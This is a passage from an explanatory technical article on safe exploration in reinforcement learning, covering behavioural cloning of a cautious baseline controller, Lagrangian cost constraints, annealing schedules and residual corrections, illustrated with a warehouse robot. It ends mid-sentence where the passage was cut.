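# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning by cloning a baseline controller and annealing constraints

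## The problem of learning safely and the proposed recipe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The method is attractive for robots, vehicles and industrial plants because people only need a way to score attempts at the task and don't have to work out in advance how to do it.

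Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, which can cause harm because an untrained policy acts more or less at random and does badly for a while before it does well. Safe exploration is the problem of getting through that period, and later periods in which the agent tries something new, without serious harm. One proposed remedy uses the cautious but suboptimal controller that many machines already have, such as a hand-written rule, a classical controller or an earlier policy. The agent first learns to copy this baseline controller, then improves by trial and error under safety constraints whose strictness changes over training. Whether the remedy works depends on how the agent behaves during training and how much of the controller's caution it retains at the end.

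### Why random exploration is unacceptable on real equipment

A crash in a simulator only wastes computing time, but a real robot could hurt people while it learns. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for this problem, gives the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble widgets and at first "might try flailing randomly" while people work nearby. A fence could protect them, as could a switch that stops the arm when somebody comes close. But neither is much use for a system that has to operate under a wide range of conditions.

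Helicopters tolerate even less error. The common ε-greedy rule explores by taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the action that currently looks best. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) point out that this rule may crash the helicopter constantly on a hovering task. They also argue more generally that an agent with no prior knowledge has to visit a dangerous state before it can label that state dangerous. Learning safely therefore requires prior knowledge, and a controller that already does the job is an obvious source.

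### Early history

Attempts to build such knowledge in are about as old as robot learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (Singh, Barto and colleagues, 1993) used domain knowledge to choose the agent's available actions, so that fewer of its experiments ended in failure. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (Smart and Kaelbling, 2002) described a framework in which the programmer specifies what the robot should do and the robot learns the fine details. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2003), an agent learned by switching among controllers that had been designed, using a standard control engineering technique, so that any order of switching was safe. The agent could explore freely, but only among the behaviors it could produce by switching between these controllers.

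*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes the winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. The entrants evolved a population of neural networks, seeding it with clones of error-free teacher policies and allowing only slight changes from one generation to the next. The competition scored performance after learning, so a low number of crashes during learning was at most a by-product.

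The recipe's closest forerunner is García and Fernández's own algorithm. It needs a baseline controller that is safe and assumed to be far from optimal. In the first stage, it stores the controller's state-action pairs and, in a new state, repeats the action stored for the most similar stored state. Storing every pair did not work. After 100 episodes and 600,000 stored pairs, the copy still kept crashing the helicopter because small copying errors added up and carried it into states unlike any in the store. The working version lets the controller act in such states and stores the actions it takes. In the second stage, the agent adds small random noise to the cloned actions and learns only from episodes that score close to the best so far. The width of the noise determines the risk, and with no noise the helicopter never crashes but also never improves.

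An agent that starts by copying a good controller still needs to be restrained after the copying ends. In their survey, García and Fernández raise two objections to methods that rely on initial knowledge alone. If that knowledge misses important states, the agent may end up with a poor policy. And once the agent resumes exploring, it can reach new states where it doesn't know how to act, so the chance of damage rises again.

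*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, brought the idea to a wider audience. The paper acknowledges that engineers can often hard-code a way to avoid danger, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb when it gets too near the ground. That works when the designers can list what might go wrong, which they probably cannot do for a power grid. The paper lists demonstrations as one of six approaches to safe exploration. A small set of them could provide a baseline policy, and the agent could then do any further learning while staying within a limited distance of that baseline. This suggestion, which the paper did not test experimentally, contains the first half of the recipe.

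### Safety as a constraint

A limit on distance from a baseline leaves open what counts as safe. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind Safety Gym, proposed that the field standardise on constrained reinforcement learning, whose usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, which is a number charged for unsafe events, and a cost limit $d$. Write $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps. The expected totals under a policy $\pi$ are

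$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big],$$

and the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

Some formulations, including the one in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), give later costs less weight than earlier ones. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, every unsafe step has a cost of 1 no matter when it happens, so $J_C$ is the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

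The running example is a warehouse robot that carries goods between shelves in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each step on which it touches a shelf or comes too close to a worker incurs a cost of 1, and the limit is $d=25$. Its existing controller drives slowly, brakes early and has an expected cost of 5. The robot is invented, but Ray and colleagues used the same limit and episode length, and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) still holds all but one of its comparison methods to a budget of 25.

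The safety margin of a policy is the cost limit minus the policy's expected cost:

$$M(\pi)=d-J_C(\pi).$$

The warehouse controller has a margin of $25-5=20$. A faster policy with an expected cost of 22 still satisfies the constraint, but it reduces the margin by 17, to 3. A policy with an expected cost of 31 has a margin of $-6$ and violates the constraint.

Because the margin is based on an average, it doesn't distinguish frequent small violations from rare large ones. With an expected cost of 5, the margin is 20 whether the agent brushes a shelf five times in every episode or takes a hundred unsafe steps in one episode out of twenty and none in the others. Ray and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, such as limiting the probability of a very costly episode or the average cost of the worst episodes, but their own experiments constrain the expected cost.

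The constraint also applies to one policy at a time, whereas training produces a long sequence of them. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore states a stronger aim, that every policy in the sequence should satisfy $J_C(\pi)\le d$. A run can exceed this limit for most of training and still end with a policy well below it. To track violations during training, Ray and colleagues report the cost rate, the total cost of a run divided by its total number of steps. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

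Suppose the warehouse robot ran for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, as the simpler robots in Safety Gym did in training. The old controller would produce about 50,000 unsafe steps, while a learner exactly at the limit would produce 250,000 without ever violating the constraint. The formalism allows the learner to use up the controller's safety margin, so an operator who values the old safety record should take this into account when choosing $d$.

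The cost rate can also be the same for an agent whose behaviour varies wildly and one that behaves steadily, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that the usual benchmark metrics either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it, and proposes a metric based on the longest runs of consecutive unsafe steps.

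### The Lagrange multiplier

The simplest way to discourage unsafe behavior is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is too low, the car earns more by driving recklessly. If it is too high, Ray and colleagues add, the agent may fail to learn anything. The designer also can't tell before training what collision rate a given fine will produce. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the agent meets it.

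The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and the constrained problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r_t-\lambda c_t$, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, so existing algorithms can solve it. Between policy updates the algorithm changes the multiplier:

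$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. The fine goes up when cost exceeds the limit and comes down when it does not. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a recent method for teams of agents, still builds on this rule.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts from a copy of its controller with $\lambda=0$ and $\eta=0.01$. The first update gives $0.01\times(5-25)=-0.2$, which the rule cuts off at zero. The multiplier stays at zero while expected cost climbs from 5 to the limit of 25, so the agent trains on reward alone during that time. If cost overshoots to 45, the multiplier grows by 0.2 per update. The multiplier is at its peak when cost returns to 25, so it pushes cost well below the limit. It then shrinks again, and the cycle can repeat.

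Stooke and colleagues diagnose this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The basic update is integral control, which responds late because it responds to the accumulated excess. They added terms that respond to the current excess and to its rate of change, and the swings in cost became much smaller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller to reduce the oscillation further and treats both earlier updates as special cases of its own.

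With unlimited data and under suitable assumptions, the Lagrangian method provably converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraint, but this guarantee concerns only the end of training. As Stooke and colleagues observe, the proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which implies that training may pass through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

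The benchmark results of Ray and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, with a Lagrangian version of it on 18 tasks. At the end of training, the Lagrangian version exceeded the cost limit by 2.6% as much as PPO did. Its cost rate over all of training, which includes costs within the limit, was 24.5% of PPO's. It earned only 24% of PPO's reward. Training from a random start therefore produced final policies that nearly met the limit, but it involved many unsafe steps.

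The method also depends on an accurate estimate of cost. Many implementations use a critic, a learned function that predicts future reward or cost from a state and an action. In one set of runs for *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, the estimates of a cost critic without a lower bound drifted to about −800 when true values lay between 0 and 100, and return collapsed.

### The recipe

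The Lagrangian method works from any starting policy, including a random one. The recipe supplies a better start and a temporary restraint:

1. Record the controller. Run it on the real task and store each state together with the action it took.
2. Clone it. Behavioural cloning is supervised training of a policy to output the actions that a demonstrator took in the same states.
3. Start reinforcement learning from the clone, which makes this a warm start. The multiplier needs a starting value as well, and one left over from earlier safe training may not suit the new run.
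4. Weaken the tie to the demonstrations as the policy improves.
5. Move the cost limit to its final value, usually while the tie is weakening.

For continuous actions such as speed or steering angle, the cloning loss is a squared error. Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Hierarchical Framework for Interpretable and Probabilistic Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who credit the idea to Michie and colleagues in 1990, clone a baseline policy so that an agent for engine maintenance can avoid random exploration. Averaged over a set $D$ of recorded states $s$ and demonstrated actions $a^E$, their loss is

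$$L_{BC}(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a^E)\sim D}\big[(a_\theta(s)-a^E)^2\big],$$

where $a_\theta(s)$ is the action of a policy with parameters $\theta$. If the warehouse controller drives at 0.6 metres per second past a doorway and the clone drives at 0.8, the loss for that state is 0.02. It would be 0.02 at 0.4 metres per second too, although only the faster clone is more likely to hit someone. A low cloning loss is therefore weak evidence about cost, and anyone following the recipe should measure the clone's own margin before going on. If the clone's expected cost is 9, say, the robot has lost 4 of its 20 before reinforcement learning begins.

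From the third step on, the agent maximises an objective with three parts:

$$J_R(\pi)\;-\;\lambda_k\big(J_C(\pi)-d_k\big)\;-\;\beta_k\,L_{BC}(\pi).$$

Here $d_k$ is the cost limit at stage $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the weight on the imitation term, which penalises distance from the demonstrations. A separate update adjusts the multiplier $\lambda_k$ according to the cost. The designer anneals $\beta_k$ and $d_k$, either on a fixed schedule or in response to results.

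### Closeness and cost limit

Designers normally let the policy move away from the controller as training proceeds, because a policy that has to match a mediocre controller stays mediocre. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) lowers the weight of the cloning loss once, from 10 to 0.01, after the first 20% of training episodes, on the grounds that keeping it high throughout may suppress exploration.

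The cost limit can rise or fall during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) raised it from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 in its Safety Gym experiments. On that schedule, the warehouse robot would begin with a working margin of 5 instead of 20, and the multiplier would start to grow as soon as expected cost passed 10. A designer could also start at 60 and tighten to 25, which gives the agent more room to discover the task. Early policies could then exceed the final limit while staying within the current one, so an accurate count of training violations has to use the final limit of 25.

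The imitation term penalises any departure from the recorded actions, dangerous or not, while the cost limit restricts only the number of unsafe steps. For example, a warehouse robot that takes a different, emptier aisle departs far from its baseline controller but may be safer. A robot that copies the controller except at one blind corner, where it brakes half a second later, stays very close to the controller but may have no safety margin left.

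## Cloning a controller and then fading out the imitation term

A policy cloned from the warehouse controller initially drives where the controller does, at roughly the same speeds. To improve, it has to try actions that the controller would not have chosen. Most algorithms for continuous actions do this with random noise. The network outputs a mean action, which at first copies the controller's, and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution around that mean. Early exploration is therefore centred on the controller's actions, and the standard deviation of the noise sets how far it spreads.

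### Exploration noise

Say the cloned robot passes a doorway at 0.6 metres per second, and any speed above 0.9 is dangerous. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the dangerous speeds start 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the robot picks one on 0.135% of steps. If it faced the same doorway on all 1,000 steps of an episode and drew the noise independently each time, its chance of at least one dangerous action would be

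$$1-(1-0.00135)^{1000}\approx 0.74.$$

Cutting the standard deviation of the noise by a quarter, to 0.075, puts the threshold 4 standard deviations away and lowers the chance of a dangerous episode to about 3%, less than a twentieth of its previous value.

If each dangerous action has a cost of 1, the larger noise adds only 1.35 to the expected cost of an episode, well within a margin of 20. But this assumes the mean speed stays where cloning put it. Once learning raises the mean to 0.7, the threshold is 2 standard deviations away, the robot crosses it on 2.3% of steps, and the added cost is nearly 23, which exceeds the margin. Real robots don't meet a doorway at every step, so these numbers only illustrate how sensitive the risk is to small changes.

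Noise in the actions also leads the agent into new states. The algorithm of García and Fernández lets the controller act in unknown states. It counts a state as unknown if the nearest stored state is farther away than a fixed threshold.

Too little exploration is also a problem. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that a standard clone can fail to cover the actions its demonstrator would take, and that reinforcement learning that relies on running the clone sometimes cannot improve it. Mixing in random actions fixes the coverage but makes the policy worse. If the random actions are rare enough to do little harm, the agent may need a great many trials to learn from them.

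### Why a clone can be less safe than its controller

So far the clone has been a faithful copy. But small copying errors can add up, as they did for the cloned helicopter policy. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the controller, averaged over the states the controller visits, and let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps,

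$$J_C(\pi_{\text{clone}})\le J_C(\pi_{\text{controller}})+T^2\epsilon.$$

With $T=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, or one mistake in 10,000 steps, the extra cost can reach 100. The warehouse controller's expected cost is 5, so its clone's could be as high as 105, a margin of −80 against the limit of 25. If each mistake added cost only on the step where it happened, the extra cost would be 0.1. The bound guarantees that the clone stays within the limit only if the error rate is at most one in 50,000.

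*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally why the bound grows with the square of the horizon. The clone makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and if it never recovers, all $T-t+1$ remaining steps can be unsafe. Over the warehouse episode, this adds up to an average of about 48 extra unsafe steps, roughly half the bound. Fewer than 10% of episodes would contain a mistake, but those would average about 500 unsafe steps each. An engineer who watched ten episodes would have more than a one in three chance of seeing no mistakes.

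Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, so a clone does this badly on some problems. It does much better if mistakes are recoverable. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the controller drives from then on. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, provided that $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states the clone itself visits. With $u=5$ and the same error rate, this bound is 0.5.

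To lower the error rate in those states, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It runs the clone, labels each state the clone reached with the action the controller would have taken, adds these examples to the training data and retrains. An automatic controller can provide the labels easily. On real equipment, though, the clone has to get into an unfamiliar state before the controller can label it, so some training violations may happen during cloning, before reinforcement learning begins.

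In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the number of demonstrations needed to clone a controller to a given accuracy can grow in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. They assume a deterministic controller, a network that can represent it exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, and training with the logarithmic loss, which scores the probability that the clone gives to the demonstrated action. If the total reward in an episode also has a fixed bound, the number of demonstrations does not depend on the horizon. Their proof considers how far the clone departs from the controller over a whole episode, while the older argument adds up errors step by step. The squared term can remain if every time step has its own parameters, or if the controller acts randomly and reward accrues at every step.

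Speeds and steering angles, however, are continuous, so a clone can match them only approximately. The logarithmic-loss result requires a closer match. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct systems in which disturbances die out on their own and the controller is smooth and deterministic. Even in these systems, a smooth, deterministic clone's error in operation can exceed its error on the controller's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. In a simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. Policies that commit to several actions at a time reduced the problem, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids it if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states.

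These are worst cases. When Foster and colleagues cloned a controller for a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode. The theory allows anything from no growth to exponential growth, so a designer has to run the clone to find out how its shortfall grows.

### Clones of a nuclear plant controller

Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) ran this test in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, using a simulated pressurised water reactor that adjusts its output to electricity demand. The baseline is a predictive controller, which repeatedly simulates the plant's future behaviour and solves an optimisation problem to decide how much boron to inject or dilute. It must keep the axial offset, a measure of how unevenly the core produces power along its height, within a strict limit. The training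 data came from 260 simulated 48-hour runs, about 80,000 state-action pairs, and DAgger added 100 more runs for each clone.

They then tested four clones on 1,000 runs of 48 hours. The clones differ in whether the network encodes all its inputs together or encodes slow, fast and external variables separately.

| Policy | Gap from the controller's commands | Runs breaking the constraint, clone alone | Runs breaking the constraint, clone plus optimiser |
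|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoding, 64 units | 0.80% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Shared encoding, 128 units | 0.98% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Separate encodings | 0.78% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Separate encodings, decorrelated | 0.68% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Original controller | 0% | 0% | – |

All four clones match the controller's commands to within 1% on average, but they all break a constraint that the controller never broke. The most accurate clone broke it in more than twice as many runs as the second most accurate. Beja-Battais and colleagues conclude that imitation accuracy is a poor proxy for safety, and the results in the table support this.

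If each broken run counts as 1 and the limit is 0, the controller's margin is 0 and the clones' margins lie between −0.022 and −0.078. When a controller has no violations and no slack, copying it imperfectly can't improve the margin and may introduce violations. Optimising controllers may be especially hard to copy safely, because the optimal plan often runs right up to a constraint.

For the results in the last column of the table, the clone's output served as the first guess for the controller's own optimiser, which then corrected it. This restored full safety for three of the clones and nearly did so for the fourth, and it cut computing time per run from 348 seconds to between 286 and 294. But the plant still depends on the original controller, so the method speeds the controller up without producing a policy that could safely replace it.

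*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) tests cloning on a simulated racing task. The expert driver broke the track limits in 31 of 120 episodes (26%). A safety filter, which changes an action only when necessary, removed every violation, but a clone of the filtered driver still broke the limits in 24 of 360 episodes (6.7%). A clone of the unfiltered driver broke them in 15% of episodes, less often than the driver itself, so copying errors can evidently make a clone safer than a reckless demonstrator.

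Cao and Borrelli reduced the rate to 1% by following each imitation update with several that move the network's actions toward the nearest actions the filter would allow. The finished policy runs without the filter.

### Fixed schedules for the imitation weight

Once reinforcement learning begins, a fixed schedule lowers the weight on the imitation term as training proceeds, regardless of how well the policy performs. An adaptive method instead adjusts how far the policy may depart from the controller according to results. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025), a study of driving policies, lowers the cloning weight linearly from 0.99 to 0 over the first 200,000 of a million training steps. It trains entirely on recorded data, so it provides little evidence of what would happen on a road during the fade.

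Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, also use a straight line, but their agent goes on to practise in a simulator. Their penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the current policy and the pretrained one. The weight at step $t$ is

$$\beta_t=\beta_0\max\Big(1-\frac{t}{T_{\text{KL}}},\,0\Big),$$

where $T_{\text{KL}}$ is the length of the fade. For a single state, the policy $\pi$ that best balances predicted reward against the penalty satisfies

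$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta_t\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the pretrained policy and $Q$ is the critic's prediction of future reward.

Because of the exponential, a linear fade changes the policy unevenly. If the critic rates one action a single point above another, a weight of 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.7. In a fade that starts at 1, the factor is 7.4 at the halfway point and about 22,000 with a tenth of the fade left. The policy therefore stays close to the pretrained one for much of the schedule, then moves quickly toward the actions the critic rates highest. If the one-point difference is an error, the fade amplifies it just as strongly.

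On simulated kitchen, maze and hand-manipulation tasks, Cho and colleagues found that fading the penalty worked better than holding it constant or leaving it out. They measured final success and the early collapse in success that can follow when a pretrained policy loses its behaviour during fine-tuning, but they did not count unsafe events. Their analysis also suggests fading the penalty more slowly when the pretrained policy is good, because staying close to it does little harm to performance, and releasing it earlier when the policy is weak.

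### The navigation robot

*Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* uses an even simpler schedule, dropping the cloning weight once, from 10 to 0.01, after the first 20% of episodes. (One formula in the paper gives the initial weight as 1 instead of 10.) The robot steers by laser range readings through four simulated environments with increasing numbers of obstacles. It trains for 300 episodes in the first environment and 1,000 in each of the others, so the drop comes after 60 episodes in the first and 200 in each of the others.

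The design differs from the recipe in that it has no separate cloning stage. The robot learns from both reward and demonstrations from the first episode. At every step, it stores the demonstrator's action alongside its own, so the cloning loss covers the states the robot actually reaches, much as in DAgger. The robot still carries out its own action, even where the demonstrator would have braked.

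The paper compares the sudden drop with an exponential decay and an S-shaped curve. The table gives success rates in environments 1 to 4, measured just after the robot trained in each one and again after it had trained in all four.

| Schedule | Just after training in each | After training in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop | 0.95, 0.88, 0.82, 0.89 | 1.00, 0.94, 0.90, 0.89 |
| Exponential decay | 0.97, 0.91, 0.92, 0.89 | 1.00, 0.83, 0.93, 0.89 |
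| S-shaped curve | 0.97, 0.95, 0.84, 0.83 | 1.00, 0.88, 0.80, 0.83 |

The paper argues that an early release helps the robot adapt. The first column doesn't support this very well, since the exponential decay did at least as well as the sudden drop in every environment just after training there. The sudden drop did better mainly at retaining and improving earlier skills, and the robot has other mechanisms for that, such as replaying old experience. The sudden drop also caused success to fall temporarily midway through the second environment, which the paper attributes to the extra exploration. The paper acknowledges that the three schedules can perform about equally well with suitable tuning.

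The choice of critic mattered more. With an ordinary neural network as critic, success in the first environment began to fall about 40 episodes after the drop, and training eventually collapsed. The critic had been trained mostly on good, demonstrated behaviour and wrongly gave high values to untried actions. *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning*, by Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus, also attributes the decline of pretrained policies to this error.

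The paper instead uses a fuzzy critic, which adds up the outputs of 600 local rules. New experience changes only the rules that apply nearby, and the rules start with small outputs, so untried actions don't begin with inflated values. With this critic, success kept rising after the drop. Small initial values are only a partial safeguard, because a value near zero is well below the reward of 2,500 for reaching the goal but still far above the −2,000 for a collision or timeout.

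In a further experiment, set in a narrow corridor, the robot failed to learn the task without cloning. Keeping the cloning weight high throughout gave about the same success rate as the two-stage schedule. The robot adjusts the weights of several parts of its own reward as it drives, and under full cloning the weight on avoiding obstacles stayed high, whereas the two-stage schedule shifted the robot toward efficiency. The paper describes this shift as better adaptation to the corridor, but some of the demonstrator's bias toward safety also faded along with the imitation term, with no gain in success rate.

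The paper reports no cost limit and no count of collisions, so it is impossible to tell how much safety the robot lost. Collisions enter the reward and lower the success rate, but timeouts do too. The success rate of 0.89 in the last environment therefore means that between 0 and 11% of test episodes ended in a collision, and the paper gives no comparable figure for the demonstrator. A real robot also reached all five targets in each of two test rooms, which is encouraging, but a robot that failed one time in ten would still reach all ten targets about 35% of the time.

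### Baseline regret

Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues (2022), in *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret*, do measure what the learner loses relative to its controller during training. Write $r_t^b$ for the reward that the baseline controller earns at step $t$ and $r_t$ for the learner's. The baseline regret is

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \max\big(r_t^b-r_t,\,0\big)\Big].$$

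Regret counts only the learner's shortfalls against the controller on individual steps. If the controller earns 5 on each of two steps and the learner earns 2 and then 9, the regret is 3, even though the learner earned more in total.

The navigation robot's demonstrator only influences the training loss, but here the controller can also act directly. At each step it proposes an action, and a rule determines whether to use that action or the learner's. The learner gets control when its policy gives high probability to the controller's actions, has little randomness, and has a mean action close to the controller's. The rule uses several past steps because, in the driving task, a series of small deviations could gradually steer the car off the road.

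Whenever the controller acts, the learner also trains on an invented experience in which it took its own action $a$ instead of the controller's $a^b$, reached the same next state and received the reduced reward

$$r-|r|\Big(1-e^{-\lVert a^b-a\rVert/\sigma^2}\Big).$$

With a reward of 10 and $\sigma^2=0.1$, an action identical to the controller's earns the full 10, while one at a distance of 0.1 earns 3.7. This encourages the learner to imitate the controller. As the learner's policy becomes less random, it takes control more often and imitation fades out without a fixed schedule.

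Dey and colleagues compared this with a plain warm start, which clones the controller and then continues with PPO or TRPO, a related algorithm that also limits the size of each policy update. Total baseline regret was 21 times lower on a simulated lunar lander (2,863 against 60,744), 11 times lower on a pendulum and 2 times lower on a walking robot. On a small real car, the average lap time fell from 13.5 to 9.4 seconds in 45 minutes of training, with very little regret.

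The method protected the walking robot only while the controller still shared control, when regret was 198. Almost 99% of the total regret of 16,814 arose after the learner had taken full control and before it matched the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. The rule transferred control before the learner was good enough, and Dey and colleagues state that their method guarantees no limit on regret.

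Baseline regret also measures reward, which can differ from safety. If the warehouse robot earns reward only for deliveries, a learner that speeds up and clips shelves could have no regret while its expected cost rises from 5 to 40. A learner that waits for every worker to pass might never hit anything, but it would have high regret. To track the safety margin, a designer would have to record the learner's cost separately and compare it with the controller's.

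## Adding a learned correction to a certified controller

A clone is an imperfect copy of its controller, so the agent may lose some of the safety margin before it has tried anything new. The alternative is to keep the controller running and train a network only to correct it. If $\pi_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the controller's action in state $s$ and $\phi_\theta(s)$ is the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, the combined policy is

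$$\pi_\theta(s)=\pi_{\text{safe}}(s)+\phi_\theta(s).$$

Training changes only $\theta$, and the controller stays frozen.

### Starting exactly at the controller

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, set the network's last layer to zero before training. The network then outputs zero in every state, so the first policy is the controller. With no copying error to accumulate, the warehouse robot would begin with an expected cost of 5 and its full margin of 20. The gradient that trains the network doesn't pass through the controller, so the controller can be any program that returns an action.

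The drawback is that the controller has to run alongside the network for as long as the system operates. A learned correction therefore can't replace a slow controller, such as the optimiser in the nuclear plant example, whereas a clone eventually can.

Even if the combined policy starts out identical to the controller, training can quickly make it worse. Silver and colleagues used a critic to train the correction, and an untrained critic can degrade even a perfect policy. They therefore trained only the critic until its error fell below a threshold.

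Exploration noise can make actions risky even when the learned correction starts at zero. *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026), which trains a correction to a frozen robot policy in simulation, also initializes the correction's last layer to zero. But it trains with PPO, which samples actions around a mean, so only the mean action initially matches the original policy's, and noisy actions pose a risk from the first step.

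### When the correction grows

The sum above does not limit the size of the correction. If the warehouse controller sets a speed of 0.6 metres per second at a doorway and the network adds 0.4, the robot passes at 1.0, above the dangerous speed of 0.9. The network can also cancel the controller's action completely.

In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared adding a learned correction to a fixed safe controller with training SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, from scratch. The corrected controller averaged fewer violations than SAC on three tasks: 16 versus 74 when balancing a pole on a cart, 1,259 versus 2,437 on a quadrotor, and 523 versus 1,896 on a four-legged robot. It averaged more on a glucose control task, 48 versus 24, though results there varied widely between runs. The researchers attribute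 the uneven results to how well the controller suits the task. Their own method, which gradually returns control to the safe controller near the safety boundary, had no violations on any of the four tasks.

A simple restraint is to cap the size of the correction. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) uses a cap of 0.3 on all three of its robot tasks. With a smaller cap, the network can't fix the original policy's mistakes, and with a larger one, learning becomes unstable. But a cap only limits how much each action changes, and a small change can still have serious consequences. A cap of 0.2 metres per second would keep the warehouse robot below 0.9 at the doorway, but the robot could still brake slightly too late at a blind corner.

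### Projecting each update onto a safe set

Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, limit how the network's parameters can change instead of limiting the size of its output. They start with a zero correction to a certified controller and check every update for safety before accepting it.

"Certified" has a precise meaning here. The controller comes with a region of states that it never leaves and a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere in the region. Under the controller, $V$ falls at every step by at least some amount $\alpha$, which depends on the distance from the target, so the system must approach the target. The learned policy must stay in the same region, use only permitted actions and satisfy

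$$V(\text{next state})-V(\text{current state})\le -(1-\gamma)\,\alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The designer uses $\gamma$ to choose how much of the controller's guaranteed progress the learner may give up. If the controller guarantees a fall of 10 in some state and $\gamma=0.9$, the learned policy must still achieve a fall of at least 1.

The algorithm collects these requirements into functions $g(\theta)$ that must all be zero or below. It can compute their values by testing a policy, but it doesn't know their gradients. Each update then has five steps:

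1. Compute an ordinary gradient step on the task loss, and shorten it if it is longer than a maximum radius.
2. Test the policy that this step would produce and record its values of $g$.
3. Combine the result with those of recent updates to estimate which parameter changes are safe.
4. Find the estimated safe change closest to the ordinary gradient step. This is the projection.
5. Test the resulting policy. If it fails, make the estimate more cautious and return to step 4. Otherwise accept it.

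The estimate in step 3 assumes that $g$ is smooth. Let $L$ be a bound on its curvature, let $\Delta\theta_i$ be the recent changes and let $g_i$ be the safety value measured after each. The algorithm considers only combinations $\Delta\theta=\sum_i c_i\Delta\theta_i$, and it requires for every constraint that

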